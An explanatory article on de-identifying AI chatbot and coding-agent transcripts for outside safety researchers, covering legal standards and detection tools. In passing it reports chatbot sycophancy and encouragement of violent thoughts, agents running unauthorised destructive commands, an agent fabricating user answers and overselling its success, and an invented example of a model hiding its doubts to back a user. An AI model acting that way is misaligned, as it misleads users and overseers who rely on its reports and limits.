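# How reliably free-text AI transcripts can be de-identified for outside safety researchers

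## What AI transcripts contain and what safety researchers want from them

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents keep transcripts, which are text records of what users typed and what the model replied. Transcripts may also include the commands the model ran and the reasoning it wrote before answering. AI safety researchers study them to learn how models behave in real use, which laboratory tests capture only in part. Few researchers outside the companies can read them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, explains that labs usually cannot share real conversations because those conversations are private.

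Suppose an outside researcher wants to check whether a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. The company holds many relevant conversations, but they contain details about users and the colleagues, children, patients and former partners they write about. The obvious solution is de-identification, which means removing or altering details that point to people. The practical problem is how many of these people the company can make unidentifiable, and how much information about the model's behaviour is lost in the process.

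### Who appears in the text

Consumer chats often contain sensitive personal information. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal matters. Respondents also judged hypothetical cases of data sharing. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information made sharing more acceptable. The purpose of the sharing made no detectable difference, even when it was to study the risks of AI to society.

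*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) reports how many shared chatbot conversations contain users' private details. In August 2025 the team collected conversations that users had shared through public links, and used a language model to search the users' side of 100,342 of them. The model found private details in 8,131, or about 8%. Addresses were the most common (3,429 detections), followed by names (1,492), which included other people's names as well as the users' own. The team calls 8% a lower bound because people had picked these chats as fit to share. The figure is also rough, since the pipeline reached 77.5% accuracy against expert annotators. In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter, so a reviewer who skims only the opening turns will miss most of them.

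Agent logs record a model acting with tools, and personal details can appear in unexpected parts of them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions from volunteers, which contain prompts, replies, file edits, shell commands and any text the tools returned. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), another large collection, averaged 45.6 tool calls per session, any of which could open a file containing somebody's name. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) had to replace access keys, user names in file paths, and the names and email addresses that the version-control program git attaches to every change. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from employees' agent sessions, also had to remove or replace private web addresses, accounts and details specific to the organisation. The people in an agent log therefore include the developer, the developer's co-workers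 and, if the agent opens a customer database, the customers.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer, add another copy of details already in the prompt. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles and told them to write placeholders such as "age" in their reasoning instead of the real values. Across eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of traces still contained at least one real value, and most of the models used a placeholder less than 1% of the time. A model deciding whether to reveal a user's age tends to write the age down first. Each question asked about a particular field in the profile, which may have encouraged this, but Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with user–chatbot conversations in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. They told six small open models not to repeat confidential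 details, and measured leak rates of roughly 80% to nearly 100% in the reasoning, against 3% to 49% in the final answers. Summaries of the reasoning can also leak. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a secret password in its answers to unauthorised requests, but that the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries Google supplied.

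In research interviews, a researcher or an AI model asks a participant about their work or life. The participant has agreed to take part, which makes the ethics easier, but the questions prompt them to share the kind of biographical details that can identify a person, such as their career, their workplace, or an unusual project.

Finally, test transcripts have invented users. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates whole conversations to probe a model for misbehaviour. Because these contain no real customers, they are by far the easiest transcripts to share. Real people's information can still get in when testers start from real material. *DelusionEval* (2026), for example, is based on the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, episodes in which a chatbot fed their false beliefs.

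### Identifiers

In an invented transcript, a user writes to a chatbot: "I'm a pharmacist at the hospital in Eastmere, in my forties, twins at home, and I can't lose this job. Denise Farrow signed my name to a stock count I never did. Do I report her?" Eastmere, also invented, has 50,000 adults. The model writes in its reasoning: "Hospital pharmacist in Eastmere, forties, twins. Says Denise Farrow forged a signature. I have one side of this and can't tell if it's true. They're upset, so I'll back them." The user then sees the reply: "Yes, report Denise. This is clear misconduct."

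A direct identifier is a detail that identifies a person by itself, such as a name, an email address or an account number. The only direct identifier in the pharmacist's transcript belongs to someone else.

The pharmacist's job, town, age band and twins are quasi-identifiers, details that don't name anyone but help single a person out in combination. Far fewer people match all four than match any one of them. Software that looks for names and numbers is unlikely to flag the word "twins".

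Sensitive attributes are details that could hurt someone if a reader knows whom they concern, such as an illness, a debt or an accusation. Here they are the pharmacist's fear of losing the job and the claim that Farrow forged a signature. A sensitive attribute does not always help identify the person, although a rare disease does.

Farrow is a third party. She never used the chatbot or accepted its terms of service, and she has no way of knowing that the accusation exists, so the user's consent does not amount to hers. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about information that several people share, gives group chats and contact lists as typical cases, where one person's decision to disclose exposes everyone else. Users do not reliably protect other people's details. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), one student admitted to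 being warier of typing in their own contact details than someone else's, and called this "not good". Another felt free to share their own details because the details were theirs. Two students' answers are weak evidence about users in general.

### De-identified, pseudonymised, anonymous

Text is de-identified once somebody has removed or altered identifying details in it, even if the people it describes can still be identified. If the company blanks out "Denise Farrow" and changes nothing else, the transcript counts as de-identified, but anyone who works in the Eastmere pharmacy could probably still name both people.

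Text is pseudonymised when codes replace identities and someone with extra information can reverse the swap. The company might write "Person 17" for Farrow and keep a list of who Person 17 is. Mollaeefar and colleagues did something close to this before their analysis, replacing each email address or phone number that their software recognised with a placeholder computed from the original value. Codes of this kind always give the same address the same placeholder, so an analyst can see that it recurs without reading it. Unless the calculation includes a secret, this consistency also lets anyone who guesses the address run the calculation on the guess and see whether the codes match.

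Text is anonymous when nobody could identify the person it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use. This depends as much on what other information is public, and how easily someone can search it, as on the text itself. An anonymous transcript can therefore stop being anonymous later even if its text stays the same.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers de-identified every log before analysis, but still decided not to release the logs in full. Several participants had already told their stories to journalists, so even the outline of a delusion might be enough to identify them.

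### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a detector finds identifiers. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 of them. The detector marks 95, and it also marks 20 stretches of ordinary text, perhaps drug names that look like surnames. Recall is the share of true identifiers that it found:

recall = 95 / 100 = 95%

Precision is the share of everything it marked that really was identifying:

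precision = 95 / (95 + 20) = 95 / 115 ≈ 83%

One minus recall, here 5%, is the share of identifying details left in the text, and these put the people in the transcripts at risk. Low precision is a problem for the researcher, because some of the 20 harmless passages removed may have been what the researcher wanted to study.

Neither number measures how many people's identities are protected. The pharmacist's transcript contains Farrow's name three times, once each in the message, the reasoning and the reply (first name only). A detector that catches the last two and misses the first has 67% recall on her name but still reveals who she is. The five missed identifiers in the larger example might be five mentions of one person or one mention each of five people.

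### What safety researchers look for

Researchers can find some of what they want in a single request and its reply. This is mostly true of harmful compliance, where a model helps with something it should refuse, though researchers need the substance of the answer to judge how much it actually helped. Misuse shows first in what users ask for. When Anthropic had Claude conversations sorted into categories for outside researchers, some categories consisted of people seeking guidance on prohibited activities. Researchers studying harmful compliance or misuse have little use for the user's name, but they may need details that a de-identification tool might remove, such as a chemical, a target or the job the user claims to have.

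Researchers need more text to study sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) and effects on vulnerable users. Moore and colleagues analyzed 391,562 messages and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. These users had come forward because they had been harmed, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary users. Declarations of romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer conversations, a pattern that researchers could not see in isolated exchanges. The long, intimate histories they need to see it are also among the hardest text to de-identify.

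Unauthorised actions are the main worry with agents, and the evidence for them is also spread across a session. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and the worst cases included destructive commands that nobody had authorised. They had a model read each session in full, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only alongside the instruction in turn 3. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly recommends checking the turns around a suspicious moment, for example five on either side. Deleting a turn because it contains a name can therefore spoil the evidence in another turn.

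Tang and colleagues' method catches only what developers noticed and complained about, so it misses successful deception. An agent can also do something dangerous and still complete its task correctly, which is one reason *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues against judging agents by outcomes alone. To find deception, a researcher has to compare what the agent told the user with the information the agent had. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a model to check agents' claims against tool outputs, logs and reasoning. Transluce found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one session, a tool for putting questions to the user failed sixteen times and returned nothing. Each time, the agent invented an answer and recorded it as the user's decision. Anyone who could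 not see the empty tool results would have found nothing wrong with the agent's summary.

This is why removing whole fields, the crudest form of protection, does so much damage. Richards and colleagues point to TraceLab, an earlier collection of coding sessions whose creators removed the prompts, tool inputs and agents' output before release. Researchers can still use such a dataset to study computing workloads, but not to tell whether an agent disobeyed or lied.

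For many studies of chat, companies may be able to withhold reasoning traces, and all the personal details repeated in them, with little loss to the research. Sheahan and Carroll used a public set of conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use, across 19 categories that included emotional reliance, self-harm and misreported work. Their predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average when the grading model could read the reasoning, and by 4.0 when it could not. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user. In that category, the error roughly tripled without the reasoning. The pharmacist's transcript is an example. The reply sounds confident, and only the reasoning shows that the model had doubts and chose to back the user anyway. The same reasoning also includes the hospital, the twins and Denise Farrow's name.

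## Deciding what standard a release must meet

The pharmacist's transcript counts as de-identified once Denise Farrow's name is blanked out, but colleagues could still recognise both her and the pharmacist. A stranger won't learn who they are from skimming it, but might after an afternoon of searching online. "De-identified" therefore means little until the company specifies a standard (how much risk it will accept) and an adversary (who might try to identify people, what they know and what they can do).

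### The two routes in US health-privacy law

The most concrete standard comes from HIPAA, the US health-privacy law of 1996. Its privacy rule covers health care providers, health plans, clearinghouses and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to companies that run consumer chatbots. It is still relevant because researchers who build de-identification tools for text often test them against its list of identifiers. HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to meet the rule.

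Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 types of identifier that belong to the person or to the person's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
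- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The organisation must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone.

This works reasonably well for tables. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%. If a table has only those three columns, making two of them coarser removes most of the risk. But a transcript has no fixed columns, and users can mention anything.

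In the pharmacist's transcript, only "Eastmere" clearly has to be removed. The job, the age band and the twins aren't on the list. Denise Farrow's name isn't either, because she is presumably a colleague rather than a relative, employer or household member. But HHS tells organisations to consider whether other people's names would help identify the subject, and Farrow's would, because a search for her could lead to the hospital.

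If the company removes Farrow's name as well, whether the text passes Safe Harbor depends on actual knowledge, which HHS defines narrowly, as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining details could identify the person. In HHS's examples, an organisation has this knowledge if it is aware that a record gives the patient's job as former president of the state university, that the press covered the patient's unusual multiple birth, or that the recipient is a relative who would recognise the case. Having read studies about re-identification doesn't count. Oddly, a company that never checks whether its transcripts identify people is therefore better placed under Safe Harbor than one that checks and finds that they do.

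The list protects even less in free text. HHS applies it to narrative notes as well as labelled fields, but only where a phrase is recognisable as an identifier. A stand-alone note of "Newark, NJ" may stay in a patient's file because it could be a home address or the site of a car accident, and chats contain many similarly ambiguous place names.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter reading in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*. They say the catch-all at the end of the Safe Harbor list already covers details like hospital abbreviations and building names. In children's cancer care, they point out, a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a service date can together identify a patient. They also cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses, yet news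 reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Under this reading, somebody has to judge which details are unique, which removes the appeal of Safe Harbor as a standard that requires no such judgment.

The other route, expert determination, relies on that kind of judgement. A person with suitable statistical or scientific experience must determine that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. HHS sets no number for "very small" and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree.

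According to HHS, a record can be linked to a person if the record stands out, another source lists the same details with names, and there is a way to match the two. For the pharmacist, an expert would ask how many people fit the description, whether a staff page or social media profile lists the same facts, and how easily the recipient could connect them. HHS's example of an obstacle is the price of voter rolls, which were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. The expert's answers go out of date as conditions like these change, so some experts put an expiry date on their findings.

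Expert determination suits transcripts better than Safe Harbor, mainly because it requires someone to specify the recipient. Its weakness is that two competent experts can disagree about what counts as a "very small" risk of re-identification, especially when the text may contain details that neither anticipated.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on the regulation. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that data is personal if it relates to someone who is identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used. A person is identifiable if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even if nobody learns their name.

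The EU's Court of Justice has defined "reasonably likely" by its exceptions. A means doesn't count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality, because the task is impossible, because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or because the law prohibits it. The EDPB reads these exceptions tightly:

- A recipient who lacks the skill to identify people, but could easily hire someone who has it, still has the means.
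- A contract is not a legal prohibition. A researcher's signed promise not to identify anyone can support technical protections but can't replace them.
- Lack of motivation is a weak argument, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, so identification that takes disproportionate effort today may not for long.

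Its list of people who might identify someone is much wider than HHS's "anticipated recipient". It includes partners, friends, colleagues, neighbours, rogue employees, journalists and criminals, although a company needn't consider all of them every time. A dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. If one of 1,000 transcripts isn't anonymous and the company handles them as one set, the GDPR applies to all 1,000.

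### EDPS v SRB

Can a transcript be personal data for the company that holds it and anonymous for the researcher who receives it? The leading case arose from the 2017 resolution of Banco Popular Español by the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, decided in their favour. A lower court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

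The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (4 September 2025) set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The Court of Justice made three findings, all relevant to transcripts.

The Court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, with no need for further analysis of its content, purpose or effect. Much of what users type into a chatbot is opinion, so a company would struggle to argue that those passages don't relate to the user.

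On the main question, the Court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone. Pseudonymisation may prevent people other than the original holder from identifying anyone, and then the data isn't personal for them. This helps companies, but only if the researcher can't identify people by other means. If the researcher can identify the pharmacist from the job, the town and the twins, the data is still personal for the researcher, even without the list saying who "Person 17" is.

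Finally, the Court held that an organisation's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depends on that organisation's own position when it collects the data. The SRB had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. An AI company in the same situation would have to tell users about outside researchers, even if the text is anonymous to those researchers.

The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the court's reasoning to the GDPR, with two limits. A recipient who works on the company's behalf, such as a contractor, is treated like the company, so the transcripts remain personal data for them. An independent research institute is assessed separately, but the text is also personal data for the institute if it is reasonably likely to pass the text on to someone who may be able to identify the people in it.

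Third parties complicate this further. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, wrote to the European Commission about a plan to make Google share search data with competing search engines. In the attached comments, the EDPB notes that the anonymisation required there covers only the person who searched, and that the GDPR still protects anyone else whose personal data is in the shared records. The setting is unusual, and the EDPB warns against applying its comments to other cases. Still, the same gap could easily arise with chat logs if a company hides its users' identities but overlooks other people named in the chats, such as Denise Farrow.

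### Isolation, linkage and inference

The EDPB's draft guidelines give three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. The board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Once final, the guidelines are meant to replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

*No record isolation* means that no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person. A record is everything in the data known to relate to the same individual, and longer records are more likely to be unique. Almost any transcript of more than a few lines will fail this test.

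*No linkage* means nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. The EDPB thinks data is likely to pass this test if its facts aren't recorded anywhere else and don't correlate with facts that are recorded elsewhere. The pharmacist's mood that evening might pass, but the job and the twins probably wouldn't.

*No inference* means that nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful, roughly, if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on their data rather than on general knowledge. The EDPB suggests testing for this dependence by removing the person's record, producing the dataset again, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If transcripts show that hospital pharmacists often worry about stock counts, a reader can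 guess that a particular pharmacist does too, even without that pharmacist's chat. But the conclusion that this pharmacist accused a colleague of forgery would no longer follow if the transcript were removed.

Data that passes all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the company must then assess whether the failure would let anyone single out a real person. Transcripts almost always fail the first criterion, so nearly all the work will be in this second stage. The company can consider what each likely holder of the data knows and can do, or it can assume the worst case for every holder. Assuming the worst case is simpler and safer, but it may lead the company to withhold text that it could lawfully share.

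### The motivated intruder

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says organisations must ask whether a motivated intruder would probably succeed in identifying somebody in the data. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody and can use the internet, libraries and public records, make enquiries, and advertise for people with information. The ICO now lists generative AI chatbots among the intruder's likely tools. Data is anonymous if the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". The guidance is under review because of a UK data law passed in June 2025, so the details may change.

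The test is useful because the company can carry it out, by having staff or an outside firm try to identify the people in a sample of transcripts. It also assumes that somebody would make the attempt, which avoids arguments about whether anyone would bother. The ICO's examples of intruders include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners, and researchers who want to show that the anonymisation is weak.

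An estranged partner knows a lot about a person that isn't public. The ICO accepts that prior knowledge can identify someone whom a stranger couldn't, as when an employee realises that an absence statistic must refer to a colleague on sick leave. It asks organisations to consider such knowledge only where they have a reasonable basis for thinking someone might have it. An educated guess about who somebody is doesn't count as disclosing personal data, even if the guess is right, because the ICO requires some certainty.

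How strict the test is depends on who gets the data. The ICO expects very robust anonymisation for a public release, because the company can't take the text back or control who reads it. The company may be able to leave in more detail if it shares the text only with a defined group under good access controls.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of which harms a release must prevent and who might cause them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) contains one, written for a pilot in which outside researchers received descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, never the conversations themselves. This threat model combines the EDPB's three criteria with the ICO's motivated intruder and covers four questions.

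What is the adversary trying to do? Anthropic counts four harms:

- Identity linkage connects a particular person to their use of Claude, or to something they discussed with it, such as their bankruptcy.
- Attribute disclosure reveals a sensitive, non-public fact about an identifiable person, even if the data never states it.
- Small-group disclosure reveals something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation.
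- Organisational disclosure connects an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product. Anthropic treats this as a matter of commercial confidentiality more than personal privacy, but includes it anyway.

Anthropic also says that learning some Claude users are job hunting is not a privacy harm, because it harms nobody in particular. Results that embarrass Anthropic don't count as a privacy harm either. The second exclusion is important for safety research because a company that could redact embarrassing findings on privacy grounds could redact most of what the researchers want to study.

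Anthropic assumes the adversary has everything published with the study, full knowledge of how the method works, and anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, including news archives, social media, public records and public collections of chats. It also assumes the adversary has the most capable AI models available and some money to run them. Anthropic gave its own testers $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more if they needed it.

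Anthropic assumes the adversary is an outsider who works only from what the company publishes. It also considered whether an adversary could interfere more directly, by planting conversations or designing a malicious study, and judged neither to be a serious risk.

An adversary succeeds by causing any of the four harms with the resources above, even without narrowing the candidates to one person. Anthropic's example is a group narrowed to twenty real people, which is much worse if the topic is ending a relationship than if it is swimming. This standard is stricter than the ICO's position on educated guesses. I think it should be, because if any of twenty people in Eastmere could have made an accusation, all twenty may come under suspicion.

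### When researchers read the text itself

Anthropic says the same principles could apply to any AI provider that shares usage data, but several of its answers depend on researchers seeing only summaries.

The largest gap is that Anthropic does not account for a recipient who knows the user. It limits the adversary's background knowledge to what the public could obtain. That is sensible when the output describes a large group of unrelated people, but a raw transcript describes one person's life in that person's own words. The pharmacist's colleagues already know about the twins and the stock count, and an ex-partner might recognise a turn of phrase. HHS, the EDPB and the ICO all take such readers into account.

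A company can reduce this risk by limiting who gets the text. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of medical data under tight security. The institute concludes that the patients' friends and relatives are extremely unlikely to see the table even if it leaks, so it leaves them out of the assessment. The same reasoning could apply to a release to a handful of vetted safety researchers with no connection to Eastmere. It no longer applies once the company posts the transcripts online, where the pharmacy staff can read them.

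Anthropic worries little about malicious researchers because they never see individual conversations, but a transcript release exposes conversations to researchers and to anyone who steals a researcher's copy. The threat model therefore also has to cover dishonest recipients, careless recipients and thieves.

Anthropic also sets aside the risk of combining studies, because each study draws its own random sample from its own time window. It says it would reconsider if it followed users over time. Researchers who study dependence on chatbots need many conversations from the same user, so the company would have to reconsider this risk from the start when sharing data with them.

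Two further additions are specific to raw text. The first is a check for passwords and access keys, which agent logs can contain. A reader could use them to break into an account without identifying anybody, and none of the four harms clearly covers that. The second is to repeat the whole assessment for third parties. An accusation against Denise Farrow counts as attribute disclosure, but a tester told only to find the user may never look for her.

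With both "Eastmere" and Farrow's name removed from the pharmacist's transcript, the company might reasonably conclude that a colleague would still be able to identify the pharmacist, but a stranger with a search engine and an AI agent would not. It could then give the text to a few vetted researchers and keep it off the public internet. It should also say that a colleague could identify the pharmacist, since the EDPB tells organisations not to call data "de-identified" if the people in it are still identifiable.

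## Finding and replacing direct identifiers

A person could remove "Eastmere" and "Denise Farrow" from the pharmacist's transcript in less than a minute, but a company with a million transcripts needs software. The usual pipeline splits the text into pieces, runs several detectors over each piece, merges their results, replaces the marked text, and checks the output for remaining identifiers.

### Splitting the text

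Many detectors can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to split long transcripts. Messages, reasoning traces and tool outputs are natural pieces, but a single tool output can run to thousands of lines and need splitting further. If a split falls between "Denise" and "Farrow", a detector may miss both halves of the name, so the pieces should overlap. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes DeidSharp, a free toolkit for clinical notes that gives a language model 2,000 characters at a time and repeats 200 of them in the next piece.

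### Patterns, lists and name recognisers

The simplest detectors are patterns that describe the format of an identifier, such as an email address or a phone number. They are fast and predictable, but other text can have the same format. For example, US bank routing numbers have nine digits, and so do many order numbers. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), a tool that scrubs chat messages before they leave the user's computer, therefore adds a checksum. It multiplies the nine digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1 in turn, adds the results, and accepts the number only if the total ends in zero. This removes roughly 90% of false alarms from random nine-digit numbers.

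Patterns can't find names, because names have no fixed format. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested patterns combined with a search for the résumé owner's name on 100 invented résumés. This caught 800 of the 900 personal details and missed the 100 referees' names, one per résumé. Chat logs have the same problem, because a company may know its account holder's name but has no record of other people's, such as Denise Farrow's.

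A list of common names and places can detect mentions of some of these people, but it misses unlisted names and wrongly matches ordinary words such as "will" and "rose". When Burkin added US Census lists to a pipeline that already had a language model, recall rose by only 0.4 points, while precision fell from 72% to 52%.

Named-entity recognition (NER) models label people, organisations and places using the surrounding sentence, so they can find names that aren't on any list. They typically err by misreading ordinary phrases. The NER model that Yashwant and colleagues used, from the free library spaCy, tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. It also sometimes extended a name across a line break into the address below. The team fixed these errors with a list of words to ignore and a rule that cut names at line breaks. They warn that each project needs its own list.

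NER models also label places without determining whether they relate to the user. Jathanna's tool tries to distinguish "Revanth lives in Wyoming" from a question about Wyoming's tax benefits by leaving a place in the text if it appears only in phrases like "tell me about". This preserves useful text but can leave a user's location in the transcript, since someone who asks about Wyoming's taxes may well live there.

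### A token classifier: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

A token classifier labels every token (a word or piece of a word). Unlike a general NER model, it can be trained specifically on examples of private information. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter in April. It has eight labels: private person, private address, private email, private phone, private web address, private date, account number, and secret (a password or access key).

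OpenAI built Privacy Filter by taking a small model that generated text, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that scores labels, and letting the model use the text on both sides of each token. It labels the whole text in one pass instead of writing out an answer token by token, and it is small enough to run on a laptop.

Each of the eight labels has four versions, for the beginning, inside and end of a span (a marked stretch of text) and for a span of one token. With one more label for ordinary text, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 options per token. Choosing the best option for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence, such as a name that begins at "Denise" and never ends. Privacy Filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the highest-scoring sequence that obeys rules about which labels can follow which. For example, only "inside person" or "end person"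 can follow "begin person". If "begin person" scores far higher than any other option for "Denise", the span will include "Farrow" even if ordinary text scores slightly higher for that word.

Six adjustable terms in a sequence's score set the balance between recall and precision. A company that wants higher recall can penalise long runs of ordinary text and favour starting and continuing private spans. Adjusting these terms doesn't require retraining, but changing what counts as private does.

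None of Privacy Filter's labels covers jobs or family details, and OpenAI says it trained the model to leave in much of the context that isn't strongly linked to a person. The model can also remove too much. In the example OpenAI published with the release, the model masks a product launch date and a project file number, neither of which obviously identifies a private person.

Privacy Filter's recall also depends heavily on nearby clues. In invented test sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers that came after a phrase like "my home landline number", 57% when the phrase came after the number, and 32% when there was no phrase. This matters for agent logs, where a tool may print a column of numbers without labels. Privacy Filter is also more likely to miss an identifier the further it is from the clue, as when a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number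 much later.

According to the model card, OpenAI's technical description of the model, Privacy Filter may also miss uncommon names, initials and access keys split across several lines of code. OpenAI calls it an aid to redaction, "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee", and advises companies to test it on their own text and keep human reviewers for sensitive material.

### Prompted language models

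A company can also ask a general language model to list the identifying details in a text. This is the most flexible kind of detector, because the company can change what counts as identifying by rewriting the prompt. For safety research, it might tell the model to mark employers but not chemicals.

The main danger is that a model may misquote the text or invent something. DeidSharp asks the model for a list of exact phrases, searches the note for each one, marks every match, and ignores any phrase it can't find. This keeps invented text out of the result, but it can also leave a real name in. If a user types "Farow" and the model lists "Farrow", the search finds nothing and the misspelt name stays.

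Burkin's results suggest that asking the model to check its own work is a bad idea. When it reviewed the details it had listed, recall fell by 25 points and precision rose by only 3. It did better at checking the findings of a different detector, an NER model trained on clinical notes. Burkin didn't let it reject places or organisations in that test, and the review raised precision by 12 points while losing only 2 of the 844 identifiers.

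### Merging the detectors

The safest way to combine detectors is to take their union, which means replacing everything that any of them marked. On Burkin's nursing notes, the language model found 95.6% of identifiers by itself and the clinical NER model found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%. If their misses had been unrelated, the union would have missed only

4.4% × 13.0% ≈ 0.6%

It actually missed 1.3%, because identifiers that are hard for one detector are often hard for the other.

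The union also keeps every detector's false alarms. Two good detectors mostly find the same true identifiers but make different false alarms, so combining them tends to lower precision. In Burkin's test, precision was 88% for the language model alone and 57% for the union.

Masking everything that any detector flags can ruin the text when there are many detectors. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran 13 detectors on emails from the energy company Enron. Together, the detectors flagged 99% of the text in people's names, but also 38% of everything else. Some of that 38% was probably identifying too, since the answer key came from the message headers. Requiring two detectors to agree reduced recall on names to 83% and raised the number of names left readable from 152 to 1,816.

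A few detectors that make different mistakes may work better than a large collection. The best trio for the Enron emails found 99.7% of the text in the identifier types the team was replacing, but also marked 23% of the other text. This result somewhat overstates how well the trio works, because the team chose it by comparing combinations on the same emails.

Overlapping spans can also leave identifiers in the text. Yashwant and colleagues sort spans by where they start and skip any that overlaps one already taken. If one detector marks "Ms Denise" and another marks "Denise Farrow", the software replaces the first span and skips the second, so "Farrow" remains. Replacing every character that any detector marked avoids this.

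If one detector crashes, the pipeline should return nothing for that transcript. A crashed detector can produce the same empty list of findings as a clean transcript, so software that carries on may release names it never checked for. DeidSharp stops the whole run if any detector fails. It also stops if the language model's answer is cut short and splitting the request doesn't help. The company can retry the failures, but it should tell researchers how many transcripts it eventually dropped, because very long agent logs seem especially likely to fail and may also be where agents misbehave in unusual ways.

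### Choosing a replacement

The pipeline must then replace each identifier. The pharmacist wrote, "Denise Farrow signed my name to a stock count I never did." There are four common ways to replace Farrow's name.

| Replacement | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "signed my name to a stock count I never did" | The forger has vanished from the sentence |
| Typed placeholder | "[PERSON] signed my name…" | Everyone named in the transcript looks the same |
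| Consistent placeholder | "[PERSON_1] signed my name…" | The software must work out which names belong to the same person |
| Surrogate | "Carol Whitlow signed my name…" | A reader may take an invented detail for a real one |

It is hard to give a person the same placeholder throughout a transcript. Yashwant and colleagues' software gives "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" the same number but gives "Andre" a different one. On the pharmacist's transcript, it would replace "Denise Farrow" with [PERSON_1] and "Denise" with [PERSON_2], so the model would seem to be telling the user to report the wrong person. A researcher could easily record this as the model's mistake.

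One person can also end up with several surrogates. Maier and colleagues generated surrogates with a secret key, so that the same name always got the same surrogate. But people in the Enron emails didn't always go by the same version of their name, and their surrogates changed between messages 38% of the time. Looser matching of names would reduce this, but it would also give more unrelated people the same surrogate.

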